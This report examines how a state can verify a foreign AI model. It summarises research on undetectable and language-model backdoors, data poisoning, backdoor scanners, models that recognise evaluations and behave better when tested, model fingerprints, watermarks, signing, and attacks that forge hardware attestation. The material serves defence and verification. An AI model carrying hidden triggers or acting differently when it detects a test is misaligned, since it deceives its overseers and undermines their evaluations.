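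Having the weights allows a tester to look inside the model as well, but a backdoor need not occupy any recognisable part of them.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can find certain backdoors in classifiers. Classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories, such as whether to approve or reject a loan application.

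In the first construction, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an existing model. An input that contains a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants, and all other inputs get the normal answer. Without the attacker's secret key, a tester who submits inputs and reads the answers has practically no chance of finding one where the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that nobody can forge the signatures. Much of internet security relies on the same assumptions.

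Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from this person, but it works only for some simple kinds of model. In the main example, many of the model's numbers are normally chosen at random and stay fixed during training. The attacker chooses these numbers in a special way, then trains the model as usual on unaltered data. No efficient method can tell the result from a clean model, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The proof also assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

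The result means that a receiving state has no general guarantee that enough analysis of a model's weights would reveal any backdoor in it. However, the second proof does not cover large language models trained in the ordinary way, and neither proof suggests that DeepSeek's models contain a backdoor.

### Backdoors in language models

Experiments on language models have given less absolute results but are closer to real use. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, but the backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, they trained a model not to misbehave on prompts that had provoked its bad behaviour. It stopped misbehaving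 on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training made it look safer than it was.

An outsider can also plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model by publishing text online that ends up in the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, these documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Researchers had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

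That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers did not establish whether so few documents could plant more dangerous behaviour, or whether the pattern holds for much larger models. Even so, a state can sincerely declare that the model it is sharing has no backdoors and be wrong.

### What detection achieves

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that can find some backdoors. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then adds these fragments to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to produce a distinctive pattern in the model's internal activity and next-word probabilities. The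 scanner recovered working triggers from several kinds of model.

The tests of the scanner covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 is 200 times larger. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces nearly the same output, so a backdoor that inserts a different flaw into each program would be harder to catch. Running such a scan helps a receiving state because an attacker then has to avoid the known methods, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

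In 2024, Anthropic tried another approach. It measured the internal activity of its own sleeper agents and could tell almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. This could serve as an alarm while a model is in use, but it is less help in deciding whether to accept the model, because the activity appears only when the trigger is present. Anthropic had also planted the backdoors itself and could not say whether the method would work on backdoors that arose in other ways.

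### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well in a test because it treats the test differently from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be from a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for humans.

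A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so the model's earlier good results had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. CAISI's hijacking tests use a simulated office with artificial emails and calendars, which a model might recognise as a test. Nobody has shown that such recognition affected the published results. A government that had a foreign model's weights could repeat Anthropic's experiment on it, but would first have to find the relevant activity.

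### Why training history matters separately

Tests can put an upper bound on how often a model fails in ordinary use. If testers draw *n* prompts at random from one kind of use and the model passes every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in that use is below about 3/*n*. If it passes 10,000 prompts without a failure, that bound is 0.03 per cent. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and that the test prompts resemble those it will receive. A backdoor breaks the second assumption, because the attacker will send a prompt that the testers would almost never draw.

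Evidence about how the developer trained the model can rule out some backdoors that tests can't. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their second backdoor depends on the attacker choosing the model's random numbers. This backdoor would be impossible if the receiving state supplied those numbers, or helped generate them, and could check that the developer had used them. A developer that had committed to its training data could not later hide a poisoned document. If someone discovered a trigger after the model was in use, investigators could search the data for its source and warn others who had trained on the same text.

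Evidence of how a model was trained also has gaps. A model trained on poisoned data has a backdoor even if its training record is accurate, and 250 poisoned documents are easy to overlook among many millions. Methods that check the record, such as Proof-of-Learning, do not measure how well a model resists hijacking, which CAISI could test directly. But behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no remaining faults, so a receiving state has reason to ask for evidence of the model's training even when it already holds the weights.

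## Signatures, fingerprints and watermarks in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025, a public dispute broke out over how Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and chips, had trained Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Huawei had published the model's weights on 30 June. It said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The claim mattered to governments too, because China was looking for alternatives to Nvidia's chips as the United States tightened its export controls.

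On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The paper argued that Huawei had built its model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model published by the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper carries six names, but the group was effectively anonymous. The paper's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025).

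Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", a model with many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each piece of text. A developer can make one by copying parts of a smaller model into several experts and training the result further, a method called upcycling. Alibaba's licence allowed others to build on Qwen 2.5 14B if they acknowledged it, so the more serious charge was that Huawei had misrepresented where its model came from.

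### The evidence against Huawei

A language model consists of a stack of layers, each containing four grids of weights that control attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. For each grid, HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. This gave four curves per model, each with one point per layer. The group then measured how closely the curves of two models rose and fell together, on a scale where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

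For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family reached 0.9. Yoon and colleagues also checked models whose ancestry was public. Nvidia had fine-tuned a Llama model (trained it further for a particular purpose), and its curves were almost identical to those of Meta's original. Alibaba's own upcycled model also resembled its smaller parent.

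Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July, stating that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). HonestAGI had also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code in the normal way and labelled it as the licences required. That reasonably answers this part of the accusation, since a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights.

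Commenters on Chinese developer forums objected that standard deviations cannot show that one model comes from another. The measure does discard a lot of information by reducing millions of weights to a single number. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a curve with several dozen points provides much less evidence than several dozen independent measurements would. HonestAGI's method assumes that the curves are smooth when it compares models with different numbers of layers. Two smooth curves can match closely by chance, and the paper did not establish how often independently trained models would reach 0.927.

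Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, later reported that the method classified 99.6 per cent of model pairs correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known relationships. But LeaFBench lacks very large models and models made by enlarging smaller ones, so the score is little evidence of how well the method detects the kind of copying alleged here.

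Someone who claimed to work on Pangu also wrote on GitHub that the team had built on other companies' models. Huawei declined to comment, and the writer did not answer questions from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

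As far as is publicly known, nobody has established whether Huawei started from Alibaba's weights. Anyone with both sets of weights can confirm that their statistics are similar, and Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, but neither fact shows that it did. In a version of their paper dated February 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin".

### How a developer signs a model

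A digital signature would not have resolved this dispute, because nobody doubted that Huawei had released the model. Signing helps a receiving state check that it has the files the developer approved. In the running example, a developer in country A sends country B a 200-gigabyte model. Suppose it arrives as 40 large files of weights and a few small ones with settings and vocabulary. The developer signs it in four steps:

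1. It computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that gives each file's name and location alongside its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with its secret key.
4. It records the signature in a public log.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the first two steps. When B receives the model, it hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest, then checks the signature and the log entry. One signature covers the whole model, and B can identify any file that has changed.

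The log protects B if A's developer signs a clean model for most customers and an altered one for B. Both signatures would be valid, but if B accepts only models that appear in the log, the developer has to record the altered version there too, where everyone can see that a second version exists. The log organises its entries in a tree of hashes, so nobody can change or delete an old one without being noticed. Proving that an entry is among a billion others takes only about 30 hashes, because each hash halves the remaining possibilities.

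Signing AI models is newer than signing ordinary software, which is routine, but standard tools for it now exist. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, who work at Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer, say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that it handles models of any size and format. A specification followed in June, and OpenSSF also credits contributors from Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. These companies do not necessarily sign all their own models. Sigstore's October listing, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labels the software "alpha", meaning an early version.

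### Who would hold the root of trust

The OpenSSF tool can use Sigstore, a free service that spares developers from guarding a secret key for years. A developer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, and receives a certificate that links a short-lived key to the developer's account. To check the signature, B specifies the account and identity provider it expects, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. B then has to trust the identity provider, the service that issues certificates and the operators of the log.

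That may be acceptable between companies, but a state in a dispute with Washington might not want to rely on an American identity provider. The tool also works with plain key pairs and with certificates that developers issue themselves, and OpenSSF keeps the same hashing scheme and signature format for all of them. Two governments could therefore exchange public keys in person when they sign an agreement and drop the outside provider without changing the rest of the procedure.

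The two governments would still need a log they both trust. Each could run its own and accept a model only if it appeared in both logs, so that neither could rewrite the record alone. They would also need a procedure for replacing a stolen key, since a thief could sign anything with it until the other government learned of the theft.

Whoever holds the keys, Sigstore signs only stored files and does not cover the origin of the training data or the model's outputs, as Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Confirming that the signed model is the one running requires hardware attestation. To find evidence of a model's ancestry, a state has to examine the model itself.

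### Fingerprints that need the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models share ancestry. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the models began training from independently chosen random weights. The test produces a p-value, the probability of finding a similarity at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The chance that an accused developer is innocent also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that this chance is 0.1 per cent.

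The test exploits the fact that the units inside a layer are interchangeable. Reordering them, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. When a developer sets the initial weights at random, every order is equally likely, and ordinary training treats all the units alike. Zhu and colleagues therefore make many copies of one model with the units in random order and compare each copy with the other model. If the two models are independent, the original should be no more similar to the other model than the copies are. Ignoring ties:

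p = (1 + number of copies more similar than the original) / (1 + number of copies)

With 99 copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. This version needs no copies and can give far smaller p-values.

The researchers tested 21 models of the same design, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The faster version of the test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words and word fragments), more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random weights and found no sign of a relationship. A developer whose model failed such a test therefore could not explain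 the result by saying that both companies had used the same public text.

However, someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these tests by rearranging its units. Zhu and colleagues have a more robust version, which compares two parts of a layer that must be rearranged together. It works on models of different designs and still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It does not give exact p-values, although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked like exact p-values.

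This would have been a better basis for accusing Huawei than a correlation between standard deviations. But it would not have shown which model was copied from the other, or whether both descend from a third. A receiving state would need release dates or training records to tell these cases apart.

Zhang and Goldstein developed a method that compares the tables in which two models store their representations of words. It looks for the reordering of one table's columns that best fits the other. If *n* is the number of columns and *c* measures the quality of the fit, the p-value is approximately:

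p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor *n*!, the number of possible orders, corrects for having chosen the best one. In one experiment, researchers gave a small Qwen model with 896 columns an entirely new vocabulary and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, the method found no significant relationship with the original. After 3.3 billion, *c* had risen to about 180 and the p-value had fallen to 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. A p-value this small rules out coincidence if the statistical assumptions hold, but the result could still be wrong because of a mislabelled file or a mistake in the analysis.

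### How accurate weight fingerprints are

*Spanner* (November 2026) compares several methods on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs include models that were fine-tuned, pruned (made smaller by removing parts) or upcycled.

| Method | What it examines | Chance of ranking a related pair above an unrelated one | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
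| AWM | Weights | 100% | 100% |
| Spanner | Weights | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| HuRef | Weights | 95.7% | 86.7% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 77.8% | 30% |

The AWM paper assembled these pairs to evaluate its own method, so the comparison may favour AWM. AWM also works only on models that divide text into tokens in the same way, which Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B do not. Spanner does not have this restriction.

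Ninety unrelated pairs are too few to support a serious accusation. If a method produces no false alarms in 90 independent trials, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an agency that compared a new foreign model with 500 unrelated models would expect five false matches. The agency could use the method to decide which models to investigate, but would need stronger evidence before accusing another state's developer.

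Some fingerprints survive pruning better than others. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that aggressively pruning whole units destroyed some fingerprints that use weights directly. Its own method, which measures how a model's attention changes between inputs, gave similarity scores of at least 0.987 for every pruned model in the test. Zhang and Goldstein detected that Meta had made one of its small Llama models by pruning a larger one, and identified which layers Meta had kept.

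Crude attempts to hide a model's origin can ruin the model. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to two models, the models' scores on a standard knowledge test fell almost to the level of guessing, yet their match to the originals was still clear. They concede that some subtler disguises might escape their method. An intelligence service with a stolen model would have the skill and the motive to look for one.

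### Fingerprints that need only outputs

An investigator with remote access sees only a model's answers, and similar answers are weak evidence of shared ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of some independently trained models were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were, even though Meta built Code Llama from Llama 2.

Unusual knowledge can reveal more about a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein recount a 2024 case in which investigators asked a model called Llama3-V to read rare characters from ancient Chinese oracle bones. Its answers helped link it to MiniCPM, a Chinese model whose developers had trained it on such inscriptions. This approach depends on finding something that only one developer would have included in its model's training.

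*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general clue, the order of the training data. Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The original developer can measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of its training texts. If texts from later in the original run tend to get higher probabilities, the suspect model probably comes from that run. Because developers usually shuffle their data at random, an independently trained model's probabilities should not follow that order.

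The effect is small, but a large sample makes it visible. If *r* is the correlation between a text's position in training and the probability that the suspect model assigns to it, and *n* is the number of texts, the strength of the evidence is approximately:

t ≈ r × √n

A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 texts gives a *t* of 1, which often happens by chance. The same correlation across a million texts gives a *t* of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

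The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of them. In the Pythia family, the three models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their makers would have gained little by evading detection. The test can also work on a service that returns only text, because the investigator can estimate the probabilities from its answers.

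It also exposed an error in a model's documentation. The name and description of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, indicate that its developers removed duplicate documents from the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers had trained it on the version with duplicates. A receiving state could use the same approach to check part of a developer's declaration about training history, if it could see the data and their order.

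Developers may be unwilling to disclose either, because of copyright claims or competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. In a dispute between states, the developer should also commit to the order before the suspect model appears. Otherwise a dishonest accuser could measure the suspect model's probabilities first and then invent an order to match them.

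Alibaba could in principle have run this test on Pangu Pro MoE, since it presumably knows the order of Qwen's training data and Huawei had published Pangu's weights. The test is much harder if an investigator has only text produced by the model and cannot query the model itself. One version for this case needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but the researchers had to repeat part of the original training, and the test lost its power after moderate fine-tuning.

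### Marks planted in a model

A developer can also prepare for a dispute by adding a mark to a model before sharing it. It might train the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret question, then put that question to any suspected copy. This is a watermark in the weights because the developer adds it on purpose, though researchers often call it a fingerprint too. Technically it is a harmless backdoor, so a receiving state that scans for backdoors might reasonably ask the developer to explain it.

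Planted marks could help with custody. If A's developer gave B and C copies with different marks, the mark in a leaked copy would show whose copy it was. But the two copies would have different hashes, so B could no longer confirm from the public log that it had received the same model as C. B would have to trust that the mark was the only difference.

Researchers disagree about how well these marks survive. Instructional Fingerprinting, one of the best known, ties a secret answer to rare words. *DNF* (2026) found that it survived fine-tuning in every case, while another mark vanished. *KinGuard* (2026), from the same month, found a version of the technique unreliable after fine-tuning and easy to erase by merging the model with another. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Instructional Fingerprinting survived between 0 and 40 per cent of the time after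 fine-tuning on French conversations. The studies used different models and training data, which may explain much of the disagreement.

Each of the three papers also proposes its own mark, which does better in that paper's tests. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) does the same, and its marks mostly survived both fine-tuning and the rounding of weights to save memory. A state should give more weight to tests by someone who did not design the mark.

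Planted marks survive ordinary changes to a model more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools built to erase these marks while preserving the model's abilities. Developers can plant tens of thousands of marks to make removing them all impractical. If a mark is missing, the model may never have had it or someone may have removed it, so its absence does not rule out copying.

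### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark in text identifies what a model wrote. Yoon and colleagues describe a common design in which software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

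Suppose the lists are equally long and change from word to word. Ordinary text would then contain about 50 per cent green words. If a passage has *T* words, of which *G* are green, the evidence for a watermark is:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 1,000-word passage with 600 green words has a *z* of 6.3. A score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion passages.

The developer usually adds this watermark as the model generates text, so the method suits models that users access remotely. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the watermark. Paraphrasing the text with another model can also remove it. A forger who learns the pattern can imitate it to make an innocent developer look responsible.

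To get around the first problem, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* trains the model itself to produce a text watermark, but only in a chosen domain, such as French. An investigator can then question a suspected copy in French and look for the statistical pattern. The mark survived every change in the paper's tests, including fine-tuning, pruning and paraphrasing. It is a watermark in both the weights and the text, since the developer trains the pattern into the weights and detects it in the answers.

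### Detecting distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities even if its developer never sees the teacher's weights. Fingerprints in the weights do not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights.

A student that learns from watermarked answers can also pick up a slight preference for the green words. If it chooses them 51 per cent of the time, *z* would be only 0.6 in 1,000 words, which is unremarkable. In 100,000 words, it would be 6.3, as strong as the evidence in the watermarked passage above. The investigator has to avoid counting repeated phrases because they would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

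Sander, Fernandez and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). With access to the student's weights, they could detect training on watermarked text with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. A positive result would not prove that the student's developer had queried the teacher directly, because a developer may accidentally collect model answers that other people have published online.

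The best-known accusations of 2026 were based on account records instead. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed the activity to them based on network addresses, request details and shared infrastructure, and said other companies had seen some of the same activity. That month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

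Such records can show that someone collected answers on a large scale, and their pattern can suggest why, but they do not show which model, if any, was trained on those answers. Outsiders also have to trust the accuser's account of the records, and both companies compete with the developers they accused.

A watermark could have supplied evidence about the student models themselves, but only if Anthropic or OpenAI had marked the answers before the accused companies collected them. A third party would then have needed the secret key to repeat the test. Anyone with that key could also write text with the same watermark, so the two sides would have had to agree on whom to trust with it.

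## Hardware attestation in Nvidia's confidential computing

A digital signature shows that a developer approved a file, but not which file a computer is running. When country B hosts country A's model, A also wants to stop B from copying the weights. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, sells a feature called confidential computing that addresses both problems. It first offered the feature on its H100 graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work.

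The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine gets the key only after producing a signed report on its hardware and software. It then runs the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the machine whose contents the owner is not meant to read or change. Companies already use this method, mainly to protect models and data from hackers and cloud providers' staff.

### From a key in the chip to the key for the weights

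Nvidia publishes few specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen et al., 2025) pieces together the H100's design from patents, presentations and the researchers' own experiments. Each GPU has a unique secret key permanently burned into the chip during manufacture. Nvidia issues a matching certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, no software on the machine can read the key.

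When the GPU starts, it first runs a small program that nobody can alter. This program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware, the chip's built-in software, before starting it. The GPU also records its security settings and derives a second key from them. It certifies this second key with its permanent key, then uses the second key to sign attestation reports.

Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so B could install it, pass the signature check at start-up, and exploit the flaw. The GPU therefore produces a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions. The verifier sends a fresh random number with its request, and the GPU includes it in the report, so B cannot reuse an old report.

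The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the report back to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, since B might have tampered with the one on the machine, and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the others. It then downloads Nvidia's signed list of reference values, the hashes expected from approved firmware and drivers, and compares them with those in the report.

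The decryption key comes last. In the procedure in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a program inside the enclave sends the evidence to a key server, which applies a rule like this:

release the key only if the signatures are valid, the certificates are current, and every measured hash matches an approved value

In the running example, A's developer would encrypt the 200-gigabyte file before sending it and keep the key server in A. B could copy the encrypted file but couldn't use it without the key. If B altered the approved software to save the weights to disk, the software's hash would change and the server would refuse to release the key.

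Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. If A later decided to withdraw the model, refusing to release the key would have no effect until B restarted the machine. A could shorten the delay by approving only software that requests permission daily, but B would then depend on A every day.

### How a processor and a GPU form one enclave

An ordinary processor directs the GPU, loading the model onto it and passing it users' requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to extend a processor's enclave to an AI chip. The chip can have its own security features, or the enclave can take control of a chip that lacks them. Nvidia's GPUs have their own security features, but they still need an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts.

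The virtual machine checks the GPU's report, and the CPU and GPU establish shared keys. All data passing between them then goes through a staging area in ordinary memory, where B's administrators can see it only in encrypted form. The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in its own memory, behind access controls. To protect them there, Nvidia's designers relied on the difficulty of opening the chip package and reading the connections inside.

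The H100 at first offered this protection for only one GPU at a time, and a single GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory could not hold the 200-gigabyte model. Nvidia later added a mode for the H100 and the similar H200 that places eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them in a single enclave. This mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve speed, but the attestation reports cover the switches as well as the GPUs.

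Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts that traffic. A customer can have an enclave with one, two, four or eight GPUs while other customers use the rest of the server. The 200-gigabyte model would fit on a single B300, a Blackwell GPU with about 287 gigabytes of usable memory (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*). Yin and Wang also found that attestation does not let customers with larger enclaves verify the software that controls the switches or the routes it sets, so A would have to trust B's operators with both. The encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but B could still disrupt the service.

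Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia has announced that Rubin will extend this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, which matters for models too large for one server.

### Which of the four claims attestation supports

Attestation mainly supports custody. If the hardware resists attack, A knows that B can decrypt this copy of the weights only inside approved software, which A can write so that it never exports them. The attestation report does not show where the machine is, which requires a separate location check. It also cannot reveal whether anyone stole a copy from A before the developer encrypted the file.

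Attestation can also help B verify the model's identity. The approved software could check the hash of the decrypted weights against the hash that the developer announced, and B could confirm from the attestation report that this software is running. B would also have to know what the software does, and A's assurance would not be enough. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that confidential computing does not protect against malicious software from the model's supplier. B could ask to read the source code and rebuild the program from it, to check that the rebuilt program has the approved hash.

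The chip's report contains nothing about how the developer trained the model. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a way to attest properties of a model when the relevant computation runs inside an enclave that joins an Intel processor to an H100. A developer that trained a model inside such an enclave could show which data and code it had used. This would be stronger evidence than a signed declaration, but it would not help with a model that already exists.

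An enclave can show that a behavioural test score came from a particular model and that the same model is now in use. B could also search the sealed weights for a backdoor, but only with software that A had approved.

### What the protection costs

Several of the groups that have measured the slowdown have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Nvidia sells the chips. Confidential.ai, Phala and Tinfoil, the companies behind three of the other studies, work on confidential computing for AI. Asad and Grunseid, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Verma and Drean wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) for Tinfoil, which runs all its models in enclaves. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under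 Intel TDX* (2026) covers the H100, which is older than Blackwell.

| Measured by | Hardware | Task | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | Answering requests | Responses take 21–30% longer |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Answering requests, adapted software | 1–7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Answering requests, adapted software | Under 1% to about 3% less output |
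| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Answering requests, standard software | 35–39% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300s | Answering requests, mostly standard software | 13–27% less output |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Answering requests, standard software | 49–118% longer between words |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | Each step takes 11–24% longer |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s or B300s | Further training of existing models | 18–32% less progress per hour |

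Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured 99.8 per cent of normal performance on the B300 for the multiplications that make up most of a model's work. The delays come from communication, because every command and piece of data has to cross the encrypted link between processor and GPU, and each crossing adds a fixed amount of time.

Standard software was written for machines where these crossings take little time, so it makes many small ones. It is also designed for the processor to prepare the next step during a transfer, but in confidential mode the processor often has to wait. Adapted software groups commands together and moves the waiting to a separate part of the program. A similar change to the loading program cut the time Yin and Wang needed to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a B300 in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds.

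The slowdown also depends on the workload. Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on eight B300s. Confidential computing more than doubled the delay between words when the server handled one short request at a time. It increased the delay by about half when the server handled 32 long requests at once, because the server did more useful work for each crossing.

If confidential mode reduces output by a fraction *s*, B needs more hardware to serve the same number of users:

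hardware needed = 1 / (1 − s)

Making up for a 3 per cent loss in throughput takes about 3 per cent more GPUs, but making up for a 27 per cent loss takes 37 per cent more. B could therefore afford to host A's model this way if it used adapted software.

Training loses more speed because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Verma and Drean found a 21 per cent loss when they retrained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight B300s. At that rate, a 100-day run would take about 127 days. Asad and Grunseid found smaller losses with different software and models, except when they used a less precise number format. Both teams used single servers, whereas developers train leading models on thousands of GPUs in many servers. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data takes a slower route through the CPUs.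 They did not measure the resulting loss, which could be much larger. Newer hardware should eventually allow encrypted direct transfers.

### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processor enclaves that Nvidia's system depends on. All three require physical access to the server and use cheap equipment.

| Attack | Equipment | What it broke |
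|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | An older type of Intel enclave, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel and AMD enclaves, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Current Intel and AMD enclaves, on servers with DDR5 memory |

TEE.fail is the most important of these attacks for AI because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech used it to extract secret keys from the processors, including keys that sign attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, they could then run AI programs outside any enclave and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

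The researchers did not have to break the GPU itself, because A's key server relies on the processor's report to show that the program asking for the key is inside an enclave. If B can forge that report, it can present a genuine GPU alongside a fake enclave and receive the key to the weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, recounts that the researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements and that Intel's checking software still gave it the highest trust rating. According to the essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

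SecurityWeek reported that researchers from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham had developed Battering RAM, an attack that gets past the defences in Intel's and AMD's cloud processors. Some of the same researchers had broken AMD's protections the year before with $10 of equipment, in an attack called BadRAM.

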